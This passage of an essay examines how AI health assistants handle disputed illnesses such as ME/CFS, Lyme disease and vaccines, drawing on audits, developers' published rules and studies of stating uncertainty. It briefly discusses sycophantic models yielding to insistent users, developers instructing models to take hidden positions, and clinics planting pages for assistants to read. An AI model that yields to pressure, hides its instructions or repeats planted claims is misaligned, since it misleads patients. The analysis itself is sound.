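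Ping and colleagues tested only challenges that were wrong, so a model could get a perfect score by never changing its answer. Such a model would wrongly reject objections like Deborah Holcomb's, who was right to object when ChatGPT suggested regular exercise for ME/CFS. A test of sycophancy on disputed questions would also need to include users who are right when they challenge the model, and to measure whether the model responds to their reasons or only to their insistence.

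### Links to clinics that sell the treatment

Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots* (November 2026) reported where six chatbots get their information on stem cells. Clinics sell stem cell treatments for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, although researchers have not confirmed that the treatments help. Jeremy Snyder and his team asked the chatbots questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" from five cities in Europe and North America. Their 540 queries produced 5,025 links, or about nine per answer.

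For-profit businesses that sold treatments accounted for 23.4% of the links, or about two per answer. The share varied widely by chatbot:

- Meta's Llama: 53%
- Gemini: 28%
- ChatGPT: 24%
- DeepSeek: 8%
- Claude: 4%
- Grok: 0.8%

Research institutions supplied 49.1% of all links, while government and other public bodies supplied only 3.7%. Limiting an assistant to official sources, as America.gov promises to do, would exclude the clinics, but it would also exclude most of the research.

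Some clinics seem to have attracted the links deliberately. About 17% of the commercial links led to businesses that offered applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people, which nobody had asked about. Snyder's team believes these businesses published pages about stem cells to appear in more searches. Clinics that sold the vein procedure for MS relied on patients' videos and Facebook groups to reach customers. A clinic today could also write pages for assistants to find.

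The figures describe the sources of the answers, not whether the answers were right. An assistant could link to a clinic while warning against it, or repeat a clinic's claims without a link. Snyder worries that a chatbot presents its answer as a "sort of ground truth" beside a small link that looks reputable. A user who doesn't open the link may never learn that the source sells the treatment.

### The 2025 audits

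Stem cells were also one of the worst subjects for chatbots in the *BMJ Open* audit of February 2025. The chatbots did better on vaccines. Across all five subjects, the researchers rated half of the 250 answers problematic, including 20% rated highly problematic, according to BMJ Group. Of the highly problematic answers, 40 were responses to open-ended questions. The chatbots nearly always sounded certain and declined to answer only twice.

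This audit is now mainly of historical interest. According to PsyPost, it tested versions including ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3.3, which companies have since replaced with much stronger models. The researchers also wrote questions designed to push the chatbots towards bad advice, so ordinary users would probably have seen fewer errors even then.

The audit is still a useful check on the stem cell study. It found that in 2025 Grok gave more highly problematic answers than expected by chance, and Gemini gave the fewest. In Snyder's study, Grok linked to clinics least often and Gemini second most often. The two studies used different versions and questions, but the contrast suggests that the share of commercial links is a poor measure of an answer's overall quality.

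A second study, which ran throughout 2025, found that chatbots tended to draw conclusions too early, a problem that matters more for disputed illnesses. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* reports that researchers gave 29 textbook cases to successive versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that doctors preserve uncertainty, whereas language models "collapse prematurely into single answers". When experts disagree, a single confident answer misleads the user even if it later proves correct.

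Even a good answer may not lead to a good decision. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, members of the public had to decide how to respond to medical problems, including whether to go to an emergency department. Live Science reports that chatbots helped them no more than an internet search. Participants did not always ask the right questions, and the replies often mixed good and bad recommendations. Tests in which researchers write the questions don't detect these failures.

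### Direct evidence on long COVID, ME/CFS and Lyme disease

Researchers have tested models directly on long COVID, though only in small studies. In *Demo*, DiGiacomo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a specialist write 20 questions that doctors might ask. GPT-4o answered them using different collections of documents, including all of PubMed and a small set of one guideline and three systematic reviews.

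One answer shows how a larger library can produce worse advice. Working from PubMed, the model endorsed exercise training, based on an article that had borrowed treatments from other diseases. Long COVID experts warn against such training because standard programmes can make symptoms worse. With the small set, the model acknowledged gaps in the evidence and said any activity must suit the patient. Answers from the small set also won most comparisons across all the questions, but GPT-4o was the judge, and the best win rate was 65%, which could be luck on 20 questions.

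The same group then built a chatbot for doctors that always consults expert guidance and adds new papers, registered trials and rated evidence. *Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares it with OpenEvidence, a commercial AI tool that gives doctors answers with citations. GPT-4o graded the answers to 50 questions about long COVID, giving the new chatbot an average of 4.31 out of 5 and OpenEvidence 4.27, practically a tie. Three OpenEvidence answers, but none of the new chatbot's, received the lowest possible score on at least one measure. Wu and colleagues do not claim their chatbot is better, and six long COVID experts are now reviewing the answers.

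No systematic test of AI assistants on ME/CFS or chronic Lyme disease appears to exist. The available evidence comes from patients who asked them a few questions and posted the results.

In the thread *OpenEvidence* on the patient forum Science for ME, rvallee (2025) called the tool's answers on ME/CFS "very misleading" and said they favoured a psychosomatic view, but thought ChatGPT and other general models did far better. Another member guessed that the bias came from the documents OpenEvidence retrieves, which is plausible because the PACE papers and the Cochrane review on exercise are prominent in the medical literature. But the complaints date from February 2025, and nobody in the discussion compared a fixed set of answers against an agreed standard. The long COVID scores do not show whether these complaints were accurate, because they concern a different illness and a later version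 of the tool.

Patients on the forum also suspect that the name of the illness changes the answer. In *OpenAi's new ChatGPT*, a member asked for a short answer on whether Simon Wessely or his critics were right. ChatGPT replied that both perspectives held validity when the question used the name "CFS", and that the critics were largely right when it used "ME/CFS". Papers that use different names may also take different positions, so a model could easily learn such a link, but the difference between two replies could also be due to chance. If the effect is real, a doctor and a patient could ask about the same illness and each receive support for what they already believed.

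Not every complaint identifies an error. In *ME/CFS Research Chatbot*, a patient asked a specialised chatbot whether exercise was safe and found its answers vague and contradictory. The chatbot said that exercise therapy can reduce fatigue but that NICE does not recommend graded exercise. Both statements have a basis, the first in trials where patients could not be blinded to their treatment and the second in the current guideline. The chatbot would have been more useful if it had explained why NICE distrusted those trials.

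The closest study on Lyme disease tested older software. Maxwell (2026), in *AI-Based Diagnostic Platform Capabilities With Lyme Disease as a Use Case*, entered the symptoms of 67 patients into three online symptom checkers in 2023. The results varied between checkers. WebMD did not recognise "brain fog", so the researchers had to enter "altered state of mind" instead. A modern assistant would understand the patient's own words, but the study does not show how it would handle the dispute over long courses of antibiotics.

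The charity Project Lyme found in *What Does AI Know About Lyme Disease* that chatbots were capable on basic facts and prevention but lacked nuance on chronic Lyme. The charity also writes that treatment for persistent symptoms may combine antibiotics with naturopathic or alternative techniques, although trials have found no lasting benefit from prolonged antibiotics. An assistant that satisfied the charity on treatment could therefore give worse advice.

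## Whom an assistant should defer to: developers' rules and the alternatives

Project Lyme judged chatbots partly by its own view of treatment, and a health ministry or a group of specialists would judge them differently. In practice, the companies that build AI assistants set the standard, and some publish their rules.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public document on how its models should behave, tells them to answer factual questions from reliable sources and to emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support". When a topic has several perspectives, the models should give the best arguments for each and divide attention among the perspectives according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". When there is no valid opposing view, they should answer plainly.

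Under OpenAI's rules, models should answer medical questions with information and a short disclaimer, but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. In one example, a user gets dizzy when standing up. A good answer explains that the usual reason is a sudden drop in blood pressure, lists common causes, and says when to see a doctor. A bad answer is "You have orthostatic hypotension", the medical name for that drop.

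Acceptance and evidence usually agree, as they do on HIV, but they can differ in a contested illness. Suppose that in 2015, 90% of specialists favoured graded exercise for ME/CFS, but a careful reader of the trials would have given it only a 50% chance of helping (both figures are invented). A model could have justified devoting nine-tenths of its answer to the case for exercise based on acceptance, or half based on the evidence. OpenAI does not explain which should count for more, or whose acceptance matters. Patient groups and medical authorities, for example, often disagreed about whether ME/CFS was a physical illness.

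OpenAI asks its models to emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support, but the strongest support available may still be weak. On a neglected illness, the best-supported position may depend on a single unblinded trial. A model could follow the rule and still make that position sound far more certain than it is.

OpenAI updated the document in August 2026 to clarify how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to its *Model Release Notes*. False premises and unsupported ones need different treatment. A user who wrote in 2017 that her antidepressant withdrawal had lasted three months was contradicting the "about one week" in NICE's guideline, but she could easily have been right.

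Some of these rules are defaults that other people can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness and objectivity, and promises that OpenAI will never intentionally compromise objectivity through its own system messages in ChatGPT. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models have more freedom. In one *Model Spec* example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A clinic that sold months of antibiotics for Lyme disease could try a similar instruction, although OpenAI's usage policies forbid some forms of deception.

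### How well the models comply

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports OpenAI's own test of whether its models follow the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe wrote 596 short prompts covering 225 of the document's clauses. GPT-5 Thinking scored each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median score was 6 or 7.

| Model | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
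| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models did better, partly because OpenAI had changed the rules since it trained the older ones. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest and was also the grader, so its grading may have been biased towards answers like its own. Guo and Wolfe reduced this risk by checking the scoring instructions against human judgements.

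The test is weak evidence of how models handle disputed illnesses. It had fewer than three prompts per clause on average, and they described simple, everyday situations in which no user kept arguing. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously because they did not weight the prompts by importance. A model could also pass every prompt and still give bad advice if the rule it followed was poor.

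### Google, Microsoft and the US government

Google's rule is stricter. Under its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, Gemini should not produce inaccuracies that could cause serious harm, including medical information that conflicts with "established scientific or medical consensus" or evidence-based practice. Read literally, this rule would have stopped Gemini from telling someone in early 2018 that antidepressant withdrawal can last for months. Google could reply that it bans only *inaccurate* statements, and this one was true. But anyone verifying the statement in 2018 would probably have checked it against the consensus. Google also doesn't explain what Gemini should do if consensus and evidence-based practice conflict.

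Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* calls for authoritative sources on factual questions and "a balanced presentation of multiple points of view" on divisive ones. Whether vaccines cause autism is both. One of Google's examples suggests a sensible way to handle it. If asked for arguments that the moon landing was fake, Gemini should explain why the claim is false, give the facts, and then mention some popular arguments for it. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* also tells users not to rely on Gemini for medical advice.

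Microsoft's rules are still a draft. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document that will guide the company's models from 2027. The document focuses on human control over very capable AI rather than on choosing between medical authorities.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets requirements for the AI the US government buys. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies how to apply it. Under the "truth-seeking" principle, language models must prioritise scientific inquiry and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". A second principle forbids developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements. If a vendor refuses to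 correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. In a letter about its own purchases, the Department of Energy (2026) says agencies must enforce both principles.

These requirements do not cover assistants that people choose for themselves, and they expire in December 2027 unless the government renews them. They could apply to America.gov if an agency bought the models behind it.

In theory, the truth-seeking principle suits contested illnesses well, but applying it depends on who decides that information is incomplete. An HHS official could report the answer "vaccines do not cause autism" as a failure to acknowledge uncertainty and cite the CDC's changed page. The vendor could defend the same answer as the result of scientific inquiry, but it would be arguing with its customer. A critique in Lawfare objects that the truthfulness requirement is unclear and that vendors can evaluate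 their own performance. Vought's memo lets agencies ask what instructions a vendor has given its model for cases where reliable information is contradictory. It does not require vendors to publish those instructions, which would help outsiders see whose views a model's answers favor.

### Four policies and three hard cases

An assistant could follow official guidance, follow the consensus among health bodies in many countries, weigh the evidence itself, or present several views and let the user choose. The table shows what each policy would probably have produced in three disputes.

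| Policy | Exercise for ME/CFS, Britain, 2015 | AZT in pregnancy, South Africa, 2000 | Vaccines and autism, US, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official guidance | Recommends graded exercise | Warns against a drug that protects babies | Calls the question open |
| Consensus across countries | Probably recommends graded exercise | Recommends the drug | Finds no link |
| Direct weighing | Reports a modest, doubtful benefit and a possible harm | Recommends the drug | Finds no link, with the best evidence on MMR |
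| Several views | Passes on patients' warnings without assessing them | Sets the president's doubts beside the trial | Sets the CDC's page beside the studies |

These three cases are biased against official guidance, because it failed in all of them. On most medical questions, the four policies would give much the same answer.

**Official guidance** has more in its favour than the table shows. Guideline panels screen and rate evidence, work that few others can repeat, and a health ministry knows which drugs its clinics stock. Nobody has given AI companies the authority to overrule a national health agency, and voters can't remove OpenAI or Google as they can a government.

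But a government has authority over what its clinics provide, not over whether a drug works. In 2000, a pregnant South African needed to know both that AZT protects babies from HIV and that public clinics generally did not offer it, and an assistant could have told her both. A defender of official guidance might add an exception for advice that changes without new evidence. That exception would cover the CDC's page on autism, but not NICE's advice on exercise, which was outdated but had not changed. To apply it, an assistant would also have to examine the evidence, which deferring to official guidance was meant to avoid.

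**Consensus across countries** is much harder for one government to distort. It also reveals uncertainty that a single country's guidance can hide, as American guidance on early AZT did in 1990.

This policy fails when health bodies rely on the same weak studies, as they did on exercise for ME/CFS. It is also slow, since a majority of five bodies changes only when the third one changes its position. An assistant could respond sooner by treating the first departure as a warning. The CDC dropped graded exercise after the PACE data were released, years before NICE did. It also departed from other health bodies on vaccines in 2025, but no new study prompted that change. So when one body departs from the rest, an assistant should look for new evidence and change its answer only if it finds some.

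**Direct weighing** does best in the table. In 2015 anyone could have compared the PACE protocol with the published paper and seen that the investigators had loosened their definition of recovery. An assistant that made this comparison could have warned patients six years before NICE did.

However, that result partly reflects hindsight, since many qualified people read the same papers in 2015 and concluded that exercise helped. Direct weighing would also have done badly on XMRV in October 2009. In the original paper, the odds of finding the virus were about 54 times higher in patients than in healthy people, a gap that chance could not plausibly explain. Readers could not have detected the laboratory contamination that probably caused the gap. An assistant that waited for other laboratories or health bodies would have avoided the mistake.

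Users can also change an assistant's judgement by arguing with it, as Ping and colleagues found when they challenged correct answers. A developer could prevent this by having its model assess each disputed question once, publishing the result, and inviting specialists to correct it. Everyone would then get the same assessment, however hard they argued. But the developer would become another guideline body, with its own commercial interests and no patients on its panel unless it invited them.

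**Presenting several views** respects the user's right to decide, and in 2015 it would at least have passed on patients' warnings about exercise. It works well when people agree on the facts but differ in what they value, for example in how much pain relief would justify the risks of surgery.

Presenting competing views without judging them works badly when the facts are in dispute. Under this policy, a pregnant woman in South Africa would have had to choose between her president's claims and the results of a clinical trial, with no help in judging either. The policy is also not neutral, because someone has to decide which views to include, and a campaign can easily create a new one. OpenAI's rule of proportionate attention reduces this problem, but an assistant cannot work out the proportions without weighing the evidence.

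An assistant can give its own assessment without taking over the decision, which is what defenders of this policy fear. It can tell the woman plainly that the drug protects babies and still leave the choice to her. A harder case is a parent who has decided against the measles vaccine. OpenAI allows its models to explain that a theory has no supporting evidence but tells them not to try to persuade the user. An assistant can still state the risk to other children, because leaving it out would hide part of what the parent is deciding.

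### Combining the policies

The policies fail in different ways, so an assistant can use one to check another. A reasonable default is to take the factual answer from agreement across countries and weigh the evidence directly to decide how confidently to give it. In 2015 such an assistant would have reported that guidelines recommended graded exercise, but that patients in the main trial knew which treatment they were getting and many other patients said exercise had made them worse. That answer would have been less accurate than today's guidance but much safer than recommending exercise without those caveats.

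The assistant should need less evidence to lower its confidence in a consensus than to adopt a rival theory. Campaigners could exploit this rule, since every study has some flaw. The CDC did something similar when it picked one alarming result from the Danish study of aluminium. An assistant can guard against this by asking whether the conclusion would still hold without the flawed study. The case against a link between vaccines and autism does not depend on any single study, because many studies reached the same result in different ways. The case for graded exercise would have been much weaker without PACE.

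### One error, many users

A doctor's mistake affects that doctor's patients, whereas an assistant can repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT health questions each week asks about exercise for ME/CFS. That makes 30,000 people. If 1,000 doctors advised 30 of them each, and each doctor independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, about 3,000 people would get bad advice. If one assistant with the same 10% chance advised them all, usually nobody would get bad advice, but one time in ten all 30,000 would. (All these figures except the 300 million are invented.)

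The average harm is the same, but the assistant's errors are harder for patients to escape and for researchers to notice. A patient who gets bad advice from one of the doctors can ask another, who will probably be right, but asking the assistant again may only produce the same mistake. And if everyone gets the same advice, researchers can't compare patients who were treated differently.

An assistant's large number of users is a better argument for monitoring and for caution about irreversible treatments than for deference to guidelines. A guideline also spreads its errors widely, and NICE's advice on graded exercise stood for 14 years. A developer can correct an assistant for all its users at once, but only if somebody notices the error.

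### What an assistant cannot examine, and what it can read

An assistant cannot feel a swollen joint or see mesh protruding through tissue, and OpenAI notes that a model rarely knows a user's full situation. It therefore has good reason to defer to the examining doctor about what is wrong with a particular patient. These limits matter little to the question of what clinical trials found, because guideline panels do not examine the patient either.

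An assistant can also ask for some of the missing information. Asking "How do you feel the day after a walk?" may reveal post-exertional malaise, which a hurried doctor could miss. Telling users to consult a professional is sensible, but people who turn to AI because they have trouble affording or getting care also need clear advice about which symptoms are urgent.

An assistant can search and read far more papers than any doctor could, so it has less need to rely on other people's summaries. But the published literature is incomplete. Patients needed a tribunal's order to get data from the PACE trial, and trials with unfavourable results often go unpublished.

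### Text planted for an assistant to find

Companies and campaigners can write pages for assistants to read, as some clinics seem to have done about stem cells. OpenAI tells its models to treat web pages as having no authority, so that they ignore any commands hidden there. This helps against a hidden instruction to recommend a clinic, but it does not help much against a false claim that the clinic's treatment works, because the claim is not a command.

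Some of the four policies are easier to manipulate than others. Presenting several views is probably the easiest to exploit, since a few websites can make a fringe claim look like one side of a debate. Direct weighing is vulnerable to fabricated studies, which take more effort to produce than websites. A government can rewrite its own official guidance in a day, but it would find it very hard to change the advice of health bodies in ten other countries.

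### Whether more capable models should defer less

Whether better models should be left to weigh evidence themselves may depend on the field. OpenAI accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in fields with objective measures of success, such as mathematics, but not where people disagree about values. Medicine falls between the two. Whether exercise relieves fatigue in ME/CFS is a question of fact, but nobody can check the answer the way a computer checks a formal proof, line by line. A claim about a drug's effects over five years may take five years to test.

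More capable models should be much better at checking medical evidence that can be checked quickly. Zamboni's 43-fold risk figure came from counting signs instead of people, and a model can find such an error by redoing the arithmetic. It can also compare a trial's protocol with its published results, or look up whether a journal has retracted a paper. In these cases the assistant can show its working, so a doctor or patient can check it themselves.

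Even a more capable model would lack data that nobody has collected. For example, there is no reliable figure for how common severe withdrawal is after many years on antidepressants, and better analysis of short trials would not produce one. More capable models could also make mistakes harder to catch, because they can produce more convincing arguments for a wrong conclusion.

Guideline panels can use better models too. Lin and colleagues have already used AI agents to update a decade-old recommendation on cataract surgery. If AI lets panels revise their advice within weeks of a new trial, it could become safer for assistants to defer to them, at least in countries where the panels stay independent.

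The best argument for less deference would be a track record. Developers could ask an assistant to predict the results of trials still under way, and compare its predictions with those of guideline panels. They would have to record the predictions before the results came out, because a model tested on old trials might have been trained on their results. Suppose the assistant and the panels disagreed about 100 trials and the assistant was right about 65. If both were equally likely to be right each time, the assistant would do that well only about 0.2% of the time. Such a result would justify giving its judgement more weight on whether treatments work. It would be much weaker evidence that the assistant could judge rare or delayed harms, since most trials are too small or too short to detect them.

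## How to state uncertainty and report minority views in a health answer

An assistant can weigh the evidence correctly and still mislead people by how it presents it. Readers may conclude that experts are evenly split if the assistant gives a discredited claim as much room as a well-tested one, and they may rely too much on a shaky finding if the assistant states it confidently. Researchers have studied both problems, though mostly with news stories and quiz questions rather than disputes between patients and doctors.

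### What happens when readers see both sides

*Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review of the dispute over the painkiller and autism, criticises news coverage from September 2025 for false balance, because it presented the US president's warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid. The science journalist Boyce Rensberger, quoted in *A dangerous balancing act*, recommended "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence" instead.

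Readers find false balance hard to correct for, even when they know how many experts hold each view. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed 393 people the results of a poll of leading economists on one of four questions. For example, 93% of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. When the economists largely agreed, people who read the two comments perceived less agreement and were less willing to let it guide government policy, although the percentages were on the same screen. When the economists were split, the comments made little difference.

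A statement of where most experts stand can undo much of the effect of presenting a contrarian view. Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022) describes three experiments by Megan Imundo and David Rapp. People who read a contrarian view of climate change thought that experts agreed less, even if the consensus view appeared beside it, and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. When participants then read a statement of the weight of evidence, this effect disappeared and their belief in the consensus grew. This is compatible with Koehler's result, because a statement of the consensus can help even if a dissenting quotation weakens its effect. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, which combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines, also found that a single message about the consensus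 made people more aware of it.

*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports three experiments in which 887 people, mostly students, watched a mock television debate about a vaccine for an invented disease. The debate made them less willing to be vaccinated, and the effect was about as large with five defenders of the vaccine against one opponent as with three on each side. Warning viewers beforehand about false balance reduced the effect slightly, and replying directly to the opponent's claims reduced it more. An assistant should therefore say which view the evidence supports and explain what is wrong with the minority's argument, because just listing medical societies that disagree with it may achieve little.

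Health answers should include dissent mainly because people will meet it elsewhere and need to know how strong the evidence for it is. Mentioning that evidence does not necessarily persuade more people. In *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026), supporters of homeopathy were no more likely to change their minds when a message mentioned favourable studies as well as the scientific consensus.

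All these methods make people more likely to believe the consensus, whether or not it is right. In 2015, for example, the statement "most specialists recommend graded exercise for ME/CFS" might have been both accurate and persuasive. An assistant should therefore also say what evidence the agreement is based on, such as "large studies in several countries" or "a few trials in which patients knew their treatment".

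### Hedges, percentages and labels

Readers can take a statement without a hedge as a confident one. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) cites earlier work in which people relied on a model's plain statements even more than on statements that it introduced with strong certainty. Hedges such as "I think" made people rely on an answer less. But bilingual participants were more likely to ignore hedges in Japanese, in which speakers routinely hedge, than in English.

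Models also express more certainty than they should. When Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to answer exam questions and include how certain it was, 15% of its most confidently worded answers were wrong. The rate was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin. GPT-4o is now old, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that newer models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, though they are underconfident on the easiest. If the pattern extends to medicine, assistants will overstate their certainty most on contested illnesses and hedge needlessly on questions such as whether HIV causes AIDS.

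Readers make the problem worse because they tend to overestimate a model's accuracy. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, when they asked 301 people to judge from a model's explanation how likely its answer was to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People were better at judging which answers to trust when the researchers matched the explanation's wording to the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

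That method would not be enough for disputed health questions, because a model can assign a high probability to outdated advice.

In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), confidence labels and percentages had surprisingly little effect on how accurate people thought a chatbot's answers were. The 5,151 American adults in the study each saw an answer about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, and the wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high. Each group also saw a confidence label, a percentage, sources, a sentence about how far sources agreed, or nothing extra. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence at 3.62, so a "low confidence" label is a weak warning. However, people lost more trust in the chatbot when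 an answer marked as high-confidence turned out to be wrong.

Stating uncertainty is difficult partly because people understand "confidence" differently. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, so she would not need to.

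A confidence figure in a health answer is also ambiguous because it could refer to the model's confidence in its answer or to the certainty of the evidence. An assistant can be 99% sure that NICE advises against fixed increases in exercise for ME/CFS and still be very unsure whether supervised exercise relieves fatigue. If it wrote "confidence: 99%" under an answer that covered both, a reader could apply the figure to the wrong claim.

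Reviewers who use GRADE often word their findings to show how certain the evidence is. They write that a treatment "reduces" pain if certainty is high, "probably reduces" it if moderate, and "may reduce" it if low. If certainty is very low, they say the evidence is very uncertain. Readers who don't know this code may take "probably" as a rough percentage or "may" as politeness. Warren and colleagues did not test these words, but their interviews suggest that an assistant should give the reason along with the hedge. For example, "It may help, but the only trial had 55 patients" is harder to misread than "It may help".

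The hedge should also appear next to the claim it qualifies. *U-Lens* (2026), a study of helping people find the uncertain parts of long answers, notes that a model can use hedges, state its confidence, explain why it is unsure, or point out what may be unreliable. A general warning at the end that "AI can make mistakes" does none of this for a particular claim.

### Three meanings of a plural answer

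Some researchers want models to reflect the variety of human opinion instead of a single average view. They call this pluralistic alignment. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three versions of it, which they illustrate with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets:

- *Overton pluralism* covers the range of reasonable views. The answer would include the cases for expanding the streets, expanding them with exemptions, and leaving them alone. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society finds acceptable at a given time.
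- *Steerable pluralism* adopts a view on request. Asked to put people with limited mobility first, the model would answer from that priority.
- *Distributional pluralism* matches the views of a population. If half the residents wanted to expand the streets, the model would give that answer half the time.

A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. It can also match a population's overall views while getting every group in it wrong. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer an option. A model that swapped the two groups' views would still match the overall figure of 50%.

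*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tests all three versions of pluralism in health, using more than 18,000 situations and multiple-choice questions drawn from existing surveys and collections of moral dilemmas. To measure Overton pluralism, the researchers listed the values at stake in each situation and used another model to check how many of them the answer expressed. The table shows three of the eight models. In the "modular" method, several small models, each trained on a different community's perspective, write comments for the main model to summarise.

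| Model | No special instruction | Told to include diverse views | Modular method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 38.6% | 40.6% | 22.2% |
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 32.2% | 18.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 20.8% | 23.7% | 18.3% |

Simply asking for diverse views worked better than the more elaborate method, but even the best-scoring answers left out most of the listed values. The scores also favour long answers, since each extra sentence is another chance to express a value. The models are old, so the results are a poor guide to what current assistants can do.

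Training can raise such scores. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded small models for covering a list of reference perspectives, avoiding repetition and using the right format. On a separate test of coverage, a model with three billion parameters scored 46.7 out of 100 after training, compared with 27.2 for the untrained model when explicitly asked for several perspectives.

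### Why these methods can mislead on facts

None of the rewards Fu and colleagues used depends on whether a perspective is true. That is reasonable for a moral dilemma, but if someone used the same method on a factual question and listed "vaccines cause autism" among the reference perspectives, the model would earn a reward for including it.

VITAL has a similar gap. One of its situations is "Abstain from vaccination", which involves the values of health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. An answer could express all three, add the false claim that the measles vaccine causes autism, and still get the full score for coverage.

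Defenders of Overton pluralism can reply that it covers only *defensible* views. This would exclude the autism claim, but only after somebody had weighed the evidence. Distributional pluralism doesn't exclude indefensible views. If about half of surveyed parents of autistic children believe that vaccines played a part, a model that matched those parents would give that answer about half the time. Steerable pluralism is safer if the assistant states which perspective it is presenting. A patient might ask for the best case for long-term antibiotics before seeing a sceptical doctor. But an assistant that adopted this view merely because she mentioned a Lyme support group would be sycophantic.

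The methods are more useful for choices that depend on values. *Conflicting health information* gives the example of someone who hears that coffee is bad for the heart and that it prevents type 2 diabetes. Both claims could be true, so the conflict is about whether to drink coffee. An assistant could present several reasonable answers, because people differ in how much each illness worries them. But if one study found that coffee harms the heart and another found that it doesn't, the assistant would need to say which study is more reliable.

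### The parts of a good answer

A good answer to a disputed health question has five parts:

1. What researchers know and how firmly, with a separate judgement for each claim.
2. Who disagrees, and about which claim.
3. What evidence would change the answer.
4. What each choice risks, including the choice to do nothing.
5. When to see a clinician, and which symptoms cannot wait.

The direct answer should come first, since some people will read no further. The parts can differ in length, and an assistant can leave one out if it would confuse more than it helps. One reason to keep the answer short is that a long one may seem more reliable than it is, as Steyvers and colleagues' result on length suggests. The three model answers below are each under 200 words and leave the details for follow-up questions.

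### Should someone with ME/CFS exercise more?

> I'd advise against increasing your activity on a fixed schedule. If exertion makes you worse hours or days later, pushing through could cause a relapse. Guidelines in Britain, the United States and Germany no longer recommend exercise as a treatment for ME/CFS. Researchers still disagree about carefully supervised exercise. It reduced fatigue somewhat in trials, but the patients knew which treatment they were getting, and many trials accepted people who don't crash after exertion. Many patients say exercise harmed them, though nobody knows how often that happens. A trial in people who do crash, using activity monitors as well as questionnaires, could change this advice. Staying within your limits is the safer choice for now, although the evidence for it is thin and long inactivity can weaken you. If you want to try doing more, I'd suggest asking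 for a physiotherapist who knows ME/CFS and starting below your usual level. A doctor should check any new symptoms, and chest pain or fainting needs urgent help. How do you usually feel the day after a walk?

The answer gives firm advice while presenting the trial findings as uncertain. The firm advice is justified because a relapse can last for weeks, whereas waiting for better evidence does most patients less harm. The answer also acknowledges that the evidence for the cautious option is weak, as NICE's critics rightly pointed out. The closing question is about post-exertional malaise, though it doesn't use the term, and the reply could change the advice.

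A dismissive answer would be "Exercise is good for almost everyone, so start gently and build up." This is close to what alarmed Deborah Holcomb. A sycophantic answer would be "You're right, exercise is poison for people with ME/CFS, and the research behind it was a fraud." That would keep a severely ill patient from overdoing it, but it presents a harm of unknown frequency as certain and calls a flawed trial fraudulent. It could also scare someone with mild illness away from activity she tolerates well.

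### Should someone take months of antibiotics for Lyme disease?

> You probably shouldn't take more antibiotics for Lyme disease if you have already had the standard two to four weeks. Some people stay ill after treatment, and their symptoms are real. But in the largest trial, patients who took antibiotics for 14 weeks did no better than those who took them for two, and long courses through a drip have caused fatal infections. Some patients and doctors believe that the bacteria survive the usual treatment. One small trial found less fatigue after an extra month of antibiotics, but the trials together show no lasting benefit. A large trial in which patients stayed better after the drugs stopped would change this advice. You will still be ill if you turn down antibiotics, so it's worth asking your doctor about treating your pain, sleep and fatigue directly, and about other illnesses, especially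 if no test or typical rash confirmed Lyme disease. A spreading rash after a new tick bite does need prompt treatment. If you already have a drip line, fever or chills need emergency help.

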